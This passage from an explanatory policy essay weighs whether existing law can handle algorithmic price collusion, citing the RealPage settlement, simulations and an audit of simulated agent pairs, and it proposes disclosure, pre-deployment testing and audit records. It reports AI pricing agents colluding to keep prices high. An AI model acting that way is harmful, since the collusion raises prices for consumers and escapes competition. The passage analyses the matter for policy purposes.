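Gardner and Londoño argue that existing laws are adequate. The RealPage settlement shows that authorities can already act against shared private data, and the Las Vegas ruling shows that using the same tool is not illegal on its own. They also point out that collusion in simulations depends on few sellers and no new entrants, and that it fell most when new competitors could enter. Affordable pricing software may help small firms enter, so restricting it could protect established ones. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) gives this view some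 theoretical support by showing that collusion to keep prices high is fragile when a participant defects.

But agents may not defect even when it would be profitable. In the audit of 1,024 simulated pairs, profitable deviations existed and the agents had not found them. New entrants are also less of a threat to collusion if they license the same software as everyone else, because separate ownership does not make their bids independent. Gardner and Londoño concede that pricing tools make it easier for a cartel to notice cheating, and that settlements bind only the parties that sign them.

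The case for relying on existing law is strongest where a provider combines competitors' private data, because authorities have already acted in such cases, and weakest for agents that learn separately, which none of the recent measures would cover. But researchers have not yet shown that separately learning agents collude in a real market, so it would be premature to restrict learning rules and lose the benefits of far-sighted agents. Requiring firms to declare their software provider, test for distortion and collusion before deployment, and keep the records auditors need would be much less of a burden, and would help show whether stronger rules are necessary.
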